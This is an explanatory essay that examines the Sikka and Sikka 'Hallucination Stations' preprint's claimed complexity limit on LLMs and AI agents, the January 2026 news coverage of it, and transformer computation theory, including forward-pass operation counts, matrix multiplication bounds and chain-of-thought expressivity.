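# What the Sikka paper's complexity limit means for AI agents and the money spent on them

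## The paper, the news reports and the argument

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and companies increasingly let them also take actions, such as booking trips, filing forms and changing code. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that there is a fixed limit on the computational complexity, a measure of how many steps a task takes, beyond which a language model can neither do a task correctly nor check whether another model has done so. The paper received little attention for six months. In January 2026 the magazine Wired wrote about it, and other technology outlets followed. The coverage presented its six-page argument, which is based on counting operations, as bad news for AI agents and the companies investing in them.

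### What a language model does

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The Sikkas give the example of "walked", which splits into "walk" and "ed". A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its settings, of which a large model has billions, come from training on example text rather than from a programmer.

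To produce a token, the computer runs the whole network once over the text so far, which is called a forward pass. It then adds the new token to the end of the text and runs the network again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes. Many recent models also write intermediate text, called reasoning tokens, before the final answer, and each of those tokens takes a forward pass too.

The Sikkas' argument starts from the fact that, for an input of a given length, a network does the same amount of arithmetic in a forward pass whatever the text is about. They measured this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. A 17-token request to explain renewable energy took 109,243,372,873 floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers), and a 17-token algebra puzzle took exactly as many. Within one pass, the network cannot slow down for a harder problem as a person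 would. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *llms and computation complexity* had already observed that a model takes a constant number of steps to generate each token, whichever token it produces.

An agent is a system in which an LLM takes actions in a loop to complete a task. To book a business trip, for example, the model writes a request to a flight-search program, which is known as a tool call. The program sends back a list of flights, which is added to the text the model reads. The model then writes the next request, perhaps to a payment service, and the loop continues until the trip is booked or a step fails. The Sikkas mention travel bookings among the uses that companies have in mind for agents, along with financial transactions, tax filings and the management of industrial equipment. Vishal Sikka uses the term "pure LLM" for an LLM that works without any programs, databases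 or outside checks around it.

### Counting the steps in a task

Computer scientists compare tasks by how fast the number of steps grows as the input grows. Reading through a list of n names once takes n steps, which is linear growth. Comparing every name with every other name takes about n² steps, which is quadratic growth. Writing out every possible group of names takes 2ⁿ steps, because each name is either in a group or out of it, and this is exponential growth. Cubic growth, n³, lies between quadratic and exponential, and the Sikkas state their theorem for tasks of cubic complexity or higher.

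| Names on the list | Linear (n) | Quadratic (n²) | Cubic (n³) | Exponential (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | about 1.1 trillion |

At ten names, the cubic and exponential columns are nearly equal. At forty, a machine that does a billion steps a second finishes the cubic task in a fraction of a millisecond and the exponential one in 18 minutes. At eighty, the cubic task would still take the same machine about half a millisecond, but the exponential one would take some 38 million years.

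The usual shorthand for this is O-notation. A method takes O(n²) steps if, once n is large enough, the number of steps never exceeds some fixed multiple of n². The notation leaves out the multiple, so 3n² and 500n² are both O(n²). It describes how the number of steps grows with n, but does not by itself give the number for a particular input.

According to the Sikkas, an LLM takes O(N²·d) steps to produce one token, where N is the number of tokens in the input and d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. The square comes from the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates every token to every other one. With an input of 1,000 tokens and a d of 3,000, the formula gives 3 billion steps; doubling the input to 2,000 tokens raises that to 12 billion. The Sikkas use lowercase n for the size of the problem inside the prompt, such as the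 number of cities on a delivery route. In their set-up, n is always smaller than N because the prompt has to describe the problem and say what to do with it.

The Sikka paper claims that if a prompt describes a task that needs more than about N²·d steps, an LLM cannot carry it out correctly.

### The authors and their paper

Vishal Sikka holds a doctorate in AI from Stanford University and was chief executive of the Indian IT services company Infosys before he founded the AI company Vianai, according to Knowledge at Wharton. His son Varin Sikka, the paper's first author, lists Stanford as his affiliation. They thank several well-known computer scientists, including Alan Kay, for advice and criticism.

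They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 10 July 2025, replaced it the next day, and put up a third version on 15 July. The paper is short, and its argument rests mainly on three examples. In one, the prompt asks for every possible string of a given length from a set of tokens. In another, it asks for the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The last is about whether one AI agent can confirm that another has found the shortest route through a set of cities. A theorem follows, with a proof of a few lines based on a 1965 result by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, and then about a page of discussion.

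The Sikkas' theorem is that an LLM given too complex a task will "unavoidably hallucinate". A hallucination usually means an invented fact, such as a court case that never happened. The Sikkas extend the term to any response to a task that the model did not actually carry out, even if the answer happens to be right. So the theorem, as worded, does not quite mean that the answer will be wrong. In the discussion, they make the slightly softer claim that the model will "in general" respond incorrectly.

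The Sikka paper's practical advice is milder than its theorem might suggest. It calls for extreme care before applying LLMs to problems that need accuracy or have "non-trivial complexity", and it points to work on composite systems and on ways to constrain LLMs with more rigorous methods. It does not advise companies to give up on agents.

It is unclear whether the paper has passed peer review. The authors' note on the preprint reads "to be submitted to AAAI-26 after reviews", referring to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the main annual conferences in the field. Papernotes' *Hallucination Stations*, an entry on a site that summarises research papers, lists the venue as "AAAI 2026". This is weak evidence, because a third-party site could easily turn a stated intention to submit into a venue. The entry also does not specify whether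 it means the main conference or one of the workshops, which AAAI held in Singapore on 26 and 27 January 2026. Journalists who covered the paper that month treated it as unreviewed. It is safest to call it a preprint whose acceptance at AAAI-26 is unconfirmed.

### The coverage of January 2026

Wired brought the paper to a wide audience and interviewed Vishal Sikka. Two of his remarks were repeated more widely than anything in the paper. He said, "There is no way they can be reliable," but he also said that the limit applies to a pure LLM and that engineers can build components around LLMs to overcome it. Readers who saw only the first remark came away with a much stronger claim than those who saw both.

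Futurism printed both, under a headline that ruled out the second. In *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, Landymore quoted the Sikkas' phrase about tasks "beyond a certain complexity" and then added that this level was "pretty low". The Sikkas never describe the ceiling as low or make a claim about "functional work" as a whole, though they do write that tasks of cubic or higher complexity come up frequently in the real world, and they name several. Only the headline and Landymore's comment take the large step from some tasks that occur in practice to functional work in general.

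The rest of the Futurism article is more careful. Landymore reported that Sikka agreed, when the interviewer asked, that people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants, a far more demanding job than most office work. He also cited a September 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, who accepted that models would never reach perfect accuracy but denied that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Landymore gave some prominence to Sikka's background as a former chief technology officer of the German software company SAP and a student of John McCarthy, who helped coin the term "artificial intelligence". That background probably did a good deal to persuade readers who could not follow the proof.

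Gizmodo's article, *AI Agents Are Poised to Hit a Mathematical Wall, Study Finds*, focused instead on artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could match people across nearly the whole range of mental work, and on the idea that agents acting without human supervision would be the way to achieve it. The writer acknowledged that the technology is useful and will improve. Near the top, the writer described AI companies as making a "bet" on full autonomy and suggested that the odds may not be good. The article presented the Sikkas' result alongside other sceptical work, including a paper by Apple researchers on the limits of reasoning models, and ended by contrasting this work with Elon Musk's prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of the year. The Sikkas do not discuss general intelligence. A limit on what LLMs can compute is relevant to it, but an agent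 could still handle invoices even if it fell well short of general intelligence.

The following week, The Register, a British technology news site, covered the response from ServiceNow, which sells AI agents and software that automates office procedures. According to *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, Briefly's digest of the Register story, ServiceNow's Amit Zavery said the Sikkas' conclusions do not apply to the company's agents because they rely less on an LLM than the agents in the paper do. ServiceNow attributes the difference to its operating experience of 20 years and 80 billion workflow instances, and says the language model is a small component of its product.

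The claim shifted again in that story, where The Register described the paper as casting doubt on whether agents can carry out "multi-step tasks". Multi-step and complex mean much the same thing in everyday speech, but not in complexity theory. An expense claim may pass through thirty trivial steps, and the total work hardly grows if the form gets longer. "Find the shortest route through these forty cities" is a single instruction, but checking every route would take any existing computer longer than the age of the universe. The Sikkas' limit concerns this second kind of difficulty. A reader who thought it concerned the number of steps would conclude that agents fail at nearly everything an office does, and could cite the paper for a claim its argument doesn't support.

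### The argument in seven premises

Put the paper and the coverage together and they yield a line of reasoning that runs from computer science to business. No single author sets it out in full. In its strongest order it goes like this:

1. An LLM does a bounded amount of computation, about N²·d steps for each token, and so cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more.
2. Reasoning tokens do not lift the bound.
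3. An agent inherits the bound from the LLM inside it.
4. Agents cannot check one another's work on tasks past the bound.
5. The valuable office work that companies want to automate lies past the bound.
6. Agents therefore cannot do that work reliably.
7. Spending that depends on their doing it will therefore fail.

Premise 1 is the Sikkas' own and is the paper's central claim. Premises 2 and 4 are needed to answer two obvious objections, which would otherwise let someone accept the limit and stay about as confident in agents as before. The first objection is that even if a single forward pass is limited, the model can work for longer, but premise 2 is that this doesn't help. The second is that even if agents make mistakes, a second agent can catch them, and premise 4 is that a second agent can't do this.

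The Sikkas hold both, but with different degrees of confidence. They present the inability to check as a corollary of their theorem. For reasoning models, they write that "intuitively" they do not believe such models escape the limit, and they promise a more rigorous analysis in later work. Their reasons are that each reasoning token still comes from the same bounded operation and that models are allowed far fewer reasoning tokens than many tasks would require.

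Premise 3, on agents, also comes from the paper, which argues for it briefly. Any task that someone gives to an LLM can also be given to an agent, so a task that is beyond the LLM is beyond the agent too. The preprint applies this to "LLM-based agents" without exception. Six months later, however, in his remark to Wired about components around LLMs, senior author Vishal Sikka confined the limit to the pure LLM. Many commercial agents are not pure LLMs in his sense, so it matters whether premise 3 is attributed to the paper or to his later remark.

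Premise 5 is a claim about the work companies do, not about the theory of computation. Part of its support comes from the Sikkas, who list vehicle routing, packing goods in warehouses, airline crew scheduling, certain database operations and software verification as practical problems whose exact solution or checking can exceed the ceiling. All of these are real problems, and some are worth a great deal of money. But the list shows only that such work exists. The Sikkas don't estimate how much of a company's work is like this, or whether the company needs the exact solution. The argument relies on Futurism's phrases "pretty low" and "functional work" to extend the claim from some valuable work to most of it.

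The conclusion about reliability, premise 6, comes from more than one source. Sikka himself said "no way they can be reliable", which is as strong as anything in the coverage. But Landymore reported that he also agreed with people in the AI industry who think hallucinations can be reined in, and the preprint goes no further than calling for care. The unqualified claim that agents cannot do the work at all comes from the headline.

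None of these sources quite asserts premise 7. Sikka and Sikka observe that most large technology companies have released agent products, but don't judge whether those products will be profitable. Landymore wrote of a "big dent" in the feasibility of agents, and Gizmodo of poor odds on a bet that was really about human-like autonomy. Readers who believed the headlines could draw the financial conclusion themselves, reasoning that an industry selling something mathematically impossible must eventually run out of customers. It would be wrong to attribute that conclusion to Vishal Sikka. In *Keynote-Vishal Sikka*, Digital Watch's summary of one of his speeches, he celebrates dramatic productivity gains from AI, warns about safety, reliability and energy use, and urges India's technologists to build systems that people can trust.

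## The claimed limit and its proof

The rest of the argument depends on premise 1, the limit of about N²·d steps. Sikka and Sikka's formula correctly describes how the computation needed for attention grows, but it is far from the actual number of operations. Their proof also does not connect the 1965 theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns to their examples. A narrower claim about a single forward pass is true, but other researchers had proved sharper versions of it before the Sikkas' paper.

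### Where N²·d comes from

The formula describes attention in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current LLMs, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Inside the network, each of the N tokens is a list of d numbers. Attention mixes information between the tokens in four stages, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) works out the cost of each:

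1. The computer multiplies each token's list by three grids of learned numbers, which gives three new lists called the query, the key and the value. With grids of d by d numbers, this takes about 3·N·d² multiplications.
2. It compares every query with every key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. One comparison takes d multiplications, and there are N² pairs, so this stage takes N²·d.
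3. It turns the N² scores into weights, so that the weights for each token add up to 1. This takes about N² steps.
4. For each token, it adds up the values of all the tokens in proportion to those weights, which takes another N²·d.

The total for one layer of the network is O(N²·d + N·d²). A model has many layers, and each also has a feed-forward stage that performs further multiplications on each token separately. The number of these multiplications grows with N·d² too.

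The Sikkas mention the N·d² term but drop it, reasoning that N is usually much larger than d now that some models accept a million tokens or more. That is reasonable for very long inputs, but Vaswani and colleagues had noted that N is usually smaller than d in machine translation, where the input is typically a sentence. Which term matters therefore depends on the length of the prompt.

The square is hard to avoid. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that computing standard attention takes quadratic time if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproven conjecture, is true. The Sikkas cite this work for their formula, but it covers how long the network takes to run, not which tasks it can do.

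### Theorem 1 and its proof

The Sikkas' Theorem 1 concerns a prompt of length N that includes a computational task "of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n < N". They write that "an LLM, or an LLM-based agent, will unavoidably hallucinate in its response" to such a prompt.

Read strictly, the theorem covers far too much, including putting a list of names in alphabetical order. O-notation gives an upper limit on the number of steps, so a task that takes n steps is also O(n³), just as a person under 30 is also under 90. The Sikkas clearly mean tasks that need at least about n³ steps, which computer scientists write as Ω(n³).

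Even on that reading, a task can meet the theorem's conditions and stay below the ceiling. Suppose a task needs n³ steps on a list of n names, with one token per name. For 1,000 names, that is 1 billion steps, while N²·d is about 3 billion for a model with a d of 3,072. Because N is larger than n, n³ can exceed N²·d only if n is larger than d, which the theorem does not require.

The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns. Roughly, they showed that a computer with enough extra time can solve problems that no program can solve in the original time. More exactly, for any reasonable function f(n), there is a yes-or-no problem that a program can solve in about f(n)·log f(n) steps but no program can solve in substantially fewer than f(n). The Sikkas leave out the logarithm, which doesn't affect a comparison between quadratic and cubic time.

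The usual proof of the theorem constructs a problem designed to be hard. The problem is to decide whether a program P, when it reads its own text, answers yes within T steps. Suppose some program K could always decide this in much less than T steps. Then another program, C, could run K on whatever text it receives and give the opposite answer. When C reads its own text, it answers no if K outputs yes, and it answers yes within T steps if K outputs no. K is wrong about C in both cases, so no such K exists. But a program allowed slightly more than T steps can solve the problem by running P and counting its steps.

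The theorem shows that some problems need more than a given amount of time, but not that matrix multiplication, airline crew scheduling or any other particular task is one of them. To show that, someone has to prove a minimum number of steps for the task, which computer scientists call a lower bound.

The Sikkas go from the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns to their conclusion in one sentence, which begins with "Consequently" and covers any task that requires more time than N²·d. The conclusion is true of a single pass, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. It is true because a machine cannot finish a task in fewer steps than the task requires, as the Sikkas say earlier in the paper. They needed to prove that their examples require that much time, and the theorem doesn't prove that.

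Hartmanis and Stearns' theorem also doesn't fully match real models, because it describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and every real model has a maximum input length. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model the Sikkas measured, the maximum is 131,072 tokens. The theorem does not establish what happens at any given length.

### What the Llama measurement shows

The Sikkas write that an LLM performs approximately N²·d floating-point operations on an input of N tokens, but the Llama count they give as an example is far higher. The model's d is 3,072, according to a copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. For 17 tokens, N²·d is 17 × 17 × 3,072, or 887,808. They measured 109.2 billion operations, about 123,000 times as many.

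Part of the difference is that the formula covers only one of the two attention products, in only one layer, and counts a multiplication and its addition as one step. Correcting for this gives about 99 million operations, still only 0.09% of the measured total. Even that may be too high, because in models of this kind each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so half of the comparisons are unnecessary. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model that generates code, halves the count for this reason.

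Nearly all the rest comes from multiplying each token's numbers by the model's parameters, the learned settings of the network. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, plus a smaller number that depends on the length of the text. Meta says the Llama model has 3.21 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter, 17 tokens take 109.1 billion operations, within about 0.1% of what the Sikkas measured. Their measurement comes to 6.4 billion operations per token.

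Attention makes up a larger share of the work as the prompt gets longer. If the computer makes every comparison, attention would be about 5% of this model's work at 1,000 tokens and half at around 19,000. It would reach half at around 37,000 tokens if the software skips the unnecessary comparisons. Either way, it would be most of the work at the maximum of 131,072 tokens. The Sikkas are therefore right about the trend for very long prompts, but for a prompt of a few sentences, N²·d leaves out almost all of the model's work.

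The error makes the limit look much lower than it is. The earlier task, which takes exactly n³ steps on a list of n items, needs 2.3 quadrillion steps when the list fills Llama's maximum length at one token per item. One forward pass over the same list takes at least 3.8 quadrillion operations, even without the unnecessary comparisons. For shorter lists, the ratio of operations to steps is even higher. So by the Sikkas' own way of counting, no list that fits in this model is long enough to put the task out of its reach.

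The number of operations in a forward pass is therefore a poor guide to what the pass can do. The model may still be unable to do the task, because those operations are fixed multiplications by learned numbers, and the user cannot reassign them to an algorithm of their choice.

### Matrices

The Sikkas' matrix example has a similar problem. The method schools teach for multiplying two n-by-n matrices finds each entry in the answer by multiplying a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, number by number, and adding up the products. This takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ in all, which is one million for two 100-by-100 matrices.

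But the prompt has to contain the matrices. Two of that size hold 20,000 numbers, so N is at least 20,000 and N² is at least 400 million. That is 400 times the number of multiplications the task takes by the school method. With a d of 3,072, the ceiling is more than a million times that number, so it doesn't rule the task out.

Larger matrices don't help the Sikkas' case, because N² grows with the fourth power of n and the task only with the third.

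| Size of each matrix | Numbers in the prompt (smallest N) | N² | Multiplications, school method | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 200 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 89 |
| 100 × 100 | 20,000 | 400 million | 1 million | 15,812 |
| 256 × 256 | 131,072 | 17 billion | 17 million | 131,072 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 2 million | 4 trillion | 1 billion | 2.8 million |

The 256-by-256 pair would fill Llama's entire window and leave no room for the instruction to multiply them. The Sikkas say that the model will fail when the matrices have more rows and columns than its vocabulary has tokens. They don't explain why vocabulary size should matter, since a model can write a long number with several tokens. Llama's vocabulary has at least 128,000 tokens, so each such matrix would have more than 16 billion entries, too many to fit in a prompt.

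Matrix multiplication doesn't require n³ steps either. The German mathematician Volker Strassen found in 1969 how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A larger matrix can be divided into a 2-by-2 arrangement of blocks, and each block can be divided the same way, so the saving applies at every level. Chan's *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2020) gives the resulting growth in the number of steps as roughly n to the power 2.81.

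*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts what followed. Decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.371 by 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is no higher than 9/4, or 2.25, and human mathematicians soon reproduced the result. Later that month the computer scientist Amir Shpilka published an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*. On 24 November OpenAI released a second proof, that no method can do better, which settled the exponent at exactly 9/4. The second proof also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each size n, which is used in the last column of the table. These are theoretical counts, and Maier does not expect them to change practical computing.

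When the Sikkas wrote their paper, mathematicians had known for 56 years that matrix multiplication can be done in less than cubic time, and nobody had proved that its exponent was even above 2. The Sikkas' other cubic example, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm for shortest paths in a network, has the same weakness. It takes n³ steps, but another algorithm might solve the problem in fewer.

Minimums of this kind are very hard to prove, and a short appeal to the time hierarchy theorem cannot replace the work involved. OpenAI's November paper also contains one for a much simpler task, checking whether all the items on a list are different. It applies to Boolean circuits, a standard model of a computer as a network of simple on-off gates, and grows only slightly faster than the length of the list. Even so, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that it was the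 first minimum for problems of this kind to grow faster than linearly. In December, the checking project Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checked proof and added a formal link from the networks in the proof to Boolean circuits (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

### Strings

The Sikkas' other example asks for every string of k tokens that can be made from a set of n tokens. There are nᵏ such strings, and any program that lists them has to write them all out, so the minimum running time here is beyond doubt. With two tokens and a length of 40, the list has about 1.1 trillion entries. A conventional program would also take exponential time, because the output is that long. The example shows that some requests are unreasonable, but this is as true for a spreadsheet or a supercomputer as it is for an LLM.

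The Sikkas then mistakenly extend the claim to "any variant" of the task, such as asking how many such strings there are. The answer is nᵏ, which takes very little arithmetic to compute. For two tokens and a length of 40, one can square 2 five times to get 2³², then multiply by 2⁸, one of the intermediate results. That takes six multiplications, instead of listing about a trillion strings. The number of steps in the most obvious method is therefore a poor guide to how many a question needs.

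### A short prompt can ask for too much

The string example does point to a better argument. The length k appears in the prompt as a number, and even ten trillion takes only 14 digits to write. Each added zero makes k ten times larger, so a short prompt can require an enormous amount of work.

The Sikkas make this argument near the end of their paper. They imagine a prompt that tells the model to perform a task of its choice that takes X floating-point operations, where X is more than the model performs on a prompt of that length. This avoids every problem with N²·d, because X can be set higher than the true count, whatever that is. The argument also needs no assumption about cubic time.

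As stated, however, the argument is close to being true by definition, because a machine that performs fewer than X operations has not performed X operations. Under the Sikkas' broad definition of hallucination, the model fails however good its answer is. A model asked to add 1 to a number ten trillion times would count as failing, even though a single addition gives the result.

A stronger version would use a problem that has no shortcut. Suppose the prompt contains a short computer program, and the task is to say whether it will have printed the word "yes" after ten trillion steps. The answer is one word, so the difficulty doesn't come from the length of the output. The time hierarchy theorem is useful here because its proof is about almost exactly this question. No method can predict the answers of all programs in much less time than it takes to run them. A network that can perform only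 a few hundred billion operations will get some of these programs wrong or decline to answer.

This limit is real and applies to a forward pass of any model, however large or well trained. It also applies to every other machine with a fixed amount of time. A computer that does a billion steps a second would need nearly three hours to run the program, so it couldn't give a dependable answer after one second either. A forward pass is unusual because its time is fixed in advance. Premise 2 covers the separate question of whether a model can get around this by producing more tokens.

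### Earlier results on a single pass

For several years before the Sikka paper, theorists had been studying what a transformer can compute, and their results are better founded than the paper's. They mostly look at how the operations are arranged rather than how many there are. Within a layer, the computer can process all the tokens at once. The layers have to run one after another, and their number stays the same however long the prompt is. A forward pass through Llama does billions of operations, but it has only 28 layers that can each build on the results of the one before.

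Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proving that a fairly realistic model of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits that may get wider as the input grows, but not deeper. Each gate in the circuit compares the number of its inputs that are on with a threshold. If some widely believed conjectures are true, the model can't exactly solve several familiar problems once the inputs are large enough, including systems of linear equations and general logic puzzles.

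This boundary is in a different place from the one in the Sikka paper. Matrix multiplication suits a wide, shallow network in principle, because each entry in the answer is a separate sum that can be computed at the same time as the others. Solving linear equations by the usual method takes a similar number of steps, so a limit based on counting steps would treat the two tasks much alike. But each round of elimination uses the results of the round before, so the rounds have to be done in order.

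Merrill and Sabharwal note that their theorem does not cover small inputs, where a transformer may solve such problems easily. They also note that it does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as every LLM does when it produces a reply of more than one token.

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved a result closer to everyday use. They studied function composition, which means looking up one fact and using it to look up another. If a prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on 15 April 1771, a question about the birthday of Frédéric's father requires both facts. They proved that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably when n·log n is greater than H·(d+1)·p. Here n is the number of people on the list, H is the number of attention heads (copies of the attention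 mechanism that run side by side), d is how many numbers each head produces, and p is the number of bits in each of those numbers.

The proof uses an example with three people. Grace knows who everyone's father is, Faye knows everyone's birthday, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier one message but cannot talk to each other. Since Faye doesn't know which father Xavier will need, her message has to cover all the birthdays. In the general version, she has to distinguish nⁿ possible lists, which takes n·log n bits. If her message is shorter, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which is the true one. An attention layer is similarly limited, because it compresses Faye's part of the prompt into d+1 numbers per head.

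For one layer with Llama's 24 heads of 128 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, the capacity is about 49,500 bits. The theorem begins to apply at around 4,100 people, though even then the layer doesn't always fail. If the list needs twice the capacity, the layer's error rate is at least one in six, averaged over all possible lists and questions. Peng and colleagues stress that the proof does not hold for more than one layer. For deeper networks they relied on unproven conjectures, as Merrill and Sabharwal had done, and they described complexity results of this kind as "mere warnings".

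Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved without needing conjectures that a transformer with L layers cannot carry out a certain chain of L lookups unless its width grows with the length of the prompt. A small network can do it with one more layer, and a single-layer network can do it if it writes out L intermediate steps.

This is the most rigorous limit of the group, but for a two-layer network with heads like Llama's, the theorem's condition holds only for prompts of about 10^1,200 tokens, far longer than any used in practice. Failures may well begin much earlier, but the theorem doesn't establish where. In Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, Peng said that larger models can solve much harder problems, but the difficulty returns if the problems grow too.

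Models have often failed at tasks far below any of these limits. According to Quanta Magazine, when Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues asked GPT-4 in early 2023 to multiply two numbers, it was right 59% of the time with three-digit numbers and 4% of the time with four-digit numbers. Multiplying four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 single-digit products and some additions, while a forward pass performs billions of operations. A shortage of operations therefore cannot explain those errors, which had more to do with what that model, now long out of date, had learned.

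Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form. In one forward pass, an LLM performs a limited number of operations in a limited number of consecutive stages, and some tasks need more operations or more stages. The limit on operations depends on model size as well as prompt length, and for short prompts it is far above N²·d. Cubic complexity is not the boundary between tasks that a single pass can and cannot complete, and nobody has proved on which side of that boundary most practical tasks fall. The Sikkas' theorem also covers complete replies and agents, so their proof would have to account for all the forward passes after the first.

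## Whether longer reasoning lifts the limit

Premise 2 is that reasoning tokens do not lift the limit on what a model can compute. The proven limits apply to a single forward pass, and a model that reasons before it answers makes thousands. The Sikkas are right that the computation for each token is bounded, but the total for the whole answer grows with every token the model writes. That total is the amount to compare with the size of a task.

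### Computation per token and per answer

The software consultant Hillel Wayne drew this distinction in a comment on the discussion site Lobsters. He objected that in their proof the Sikkas confuse the work an LLM does to predict the next token with the work it does to produce its whole output. By the same logic, he wrote, a processor could not sort a list, because it does only a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle. A processor sorts lists over many cycles. Wayne argued that an LLM that makes enough predictions can likewise solve any decidable problem, meaning one that some program can always answer correctly in finite time.

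Sikka and Sikka describe a reply as a series of tokens, each with its own calculation of about N²·d steps, but their theorem compares the whole task with only one of those calculations. Even without any reasoning, a full reply can take far more computation than that. The product of two 100-by-100 matrices has 10,000 entries, so a model that writes out the answer runs at least 10,000 times. The Llama model they measured does about 6.4 billion operations for each new token, or at least 64 trillion over 10,000 tokens.

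Their argument about a prompt that demands more operations (X) than the model performs in its response has the same weakness. They assume that the prompt's length and the model's dimensions determine how many operations the response takes. But two prompts of equal length can lead to replies of ten tokens and ten thousand. Such an X exists only if something caps the length of the reply. Commercial models have such caps, so the argument is then about token budgets.

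### How written steps carry a computation forward

Extra passes would be of little use if each one started afresh, but each pass reads what the earlier ones wrote. Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box, and asks where someone who starts at box 1 ends up after 200 moves. Within a single pass, the network has to follow the whole chain internally, and Llama has only 28 layers in which to do one lookup after another. If the model writes down each move, it needs only one lookup per pass:

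1. In the first pass, it looks up box 1 in the prompt, finds 417 and writes "417".
2. In the second pass, the latest token is 417, so it looks up box 417, finds 36 and writes "36".
3. After 200 passes, the latest number is the answer.

The last pass is no harder than the first, because the text holds the result so far. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that one token per move is enough for this task, even for a model that can carry very little information from one part of a text to another.

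The method works for any algorithm, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed with a Turing machine. This is a theoretical computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. It is slow, but it can run any algorithm. In their construction, each token records one step: the symbol the machine wrote, the direction it moved and its new internal state. To work out the next step, the network needs three pieces of information:

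- the current state, which is in the latest token;
- the machine's position on the tape, which it gets by adding up all the earlier moves;
- the symbol at that position, which it gets by finding the last token that records a change there.

The model then applies the matching rule, which is stored in its weights, and writes the next token. A computation of t steps takes t tokens.

The difficult part is recognising when the machine returns to an earlier position. Attention produces averages, not sums, so position 12 becomes 12/50 after 50 steps and 12/80 after 80. Merrill and Sabharwal pair the first average with 1/50 and the second with 1/80, then rescale each pair to a standard length. This cancels the divisor, and two results then match exactly only if the positions are the same.

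How much a model gains from longer reasoning depends on how many tokens it writes. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight at best. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any machine with a fixed amount of memory, which a single pass cannot do if standard conjectures hold. If it grows as a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve the same yes-or-no problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, and no others.

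That last group includes every yes-or-no problem with a cubic algorithm. For each one, some transformer always gets the right answer by writing about n³ tokens, so the Sikkas' Theorem 1 is false for replies of unlimited length. The 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* confirms Wayne's broader point that transformers can simulate any Turing machine when there is no limit on tokens.

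These results are about what a transformer could do with suitable weights, whether or not training would find them. Tzamos (2026) and others at the company Percepta built such weights directly. Their transformer runs C programs by generating a record of the execution token by token. It runs for millions of steps, at more than 30,000 tokens a second, without calling any outside software.

### A time hierarchy measured in tokens

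The Sikkas' proof applies the time hierarchy theorem to an LLM, which requires knowing how much time the LLM has. The length of the prompt determines that time for a one-token answer, but when a model reasons, the time depends on how many tokens it generates, so the hierarchy has to be defined in terms of token budgets.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that such a hierarchy exists. ("Chain of thought" is the researchers' term for written reasoning.) Let r(n) be the number of tokens a model may write for an input of length n. For any ε above zero, however small, transformers with a budget of about r(n)^(1+ε) can solve some problem that no transformer can solve with a budget of about r(n). For example, raising the budget from n² to n^2.02 lets transformers solve problems they couldn't solve before.

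The usual proof of a time hierarchy needs one program to run another. The researchers saw no clean way for a transformer to do this, so they used Turing machines instead. A Turing machine can do the work of t tokens in at most about t³ steps. By the 1965 theorem, some problem takes a Turing machine more than t³ steps but no more than about t⁹. A transformer can solve that problem with t⁹ tokens but not with t.

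They narrowed this very wide gap with a technique called padding. Suppose that going from n² to n^2.2 tokens never helped. Adding meaningless symbols to an input makes it longer, so the same number of tokens becomes a smaller power of its length. The supposition about small budgets therefore carries over to larger ones, and going to n^2.4 would not help either. Repeating the argument extends this to n^2.8 and eventually to n^18. But n^18 is the ninth power of n², and the first part of the proof showed that an increase that large does help, so the supposition must be false.

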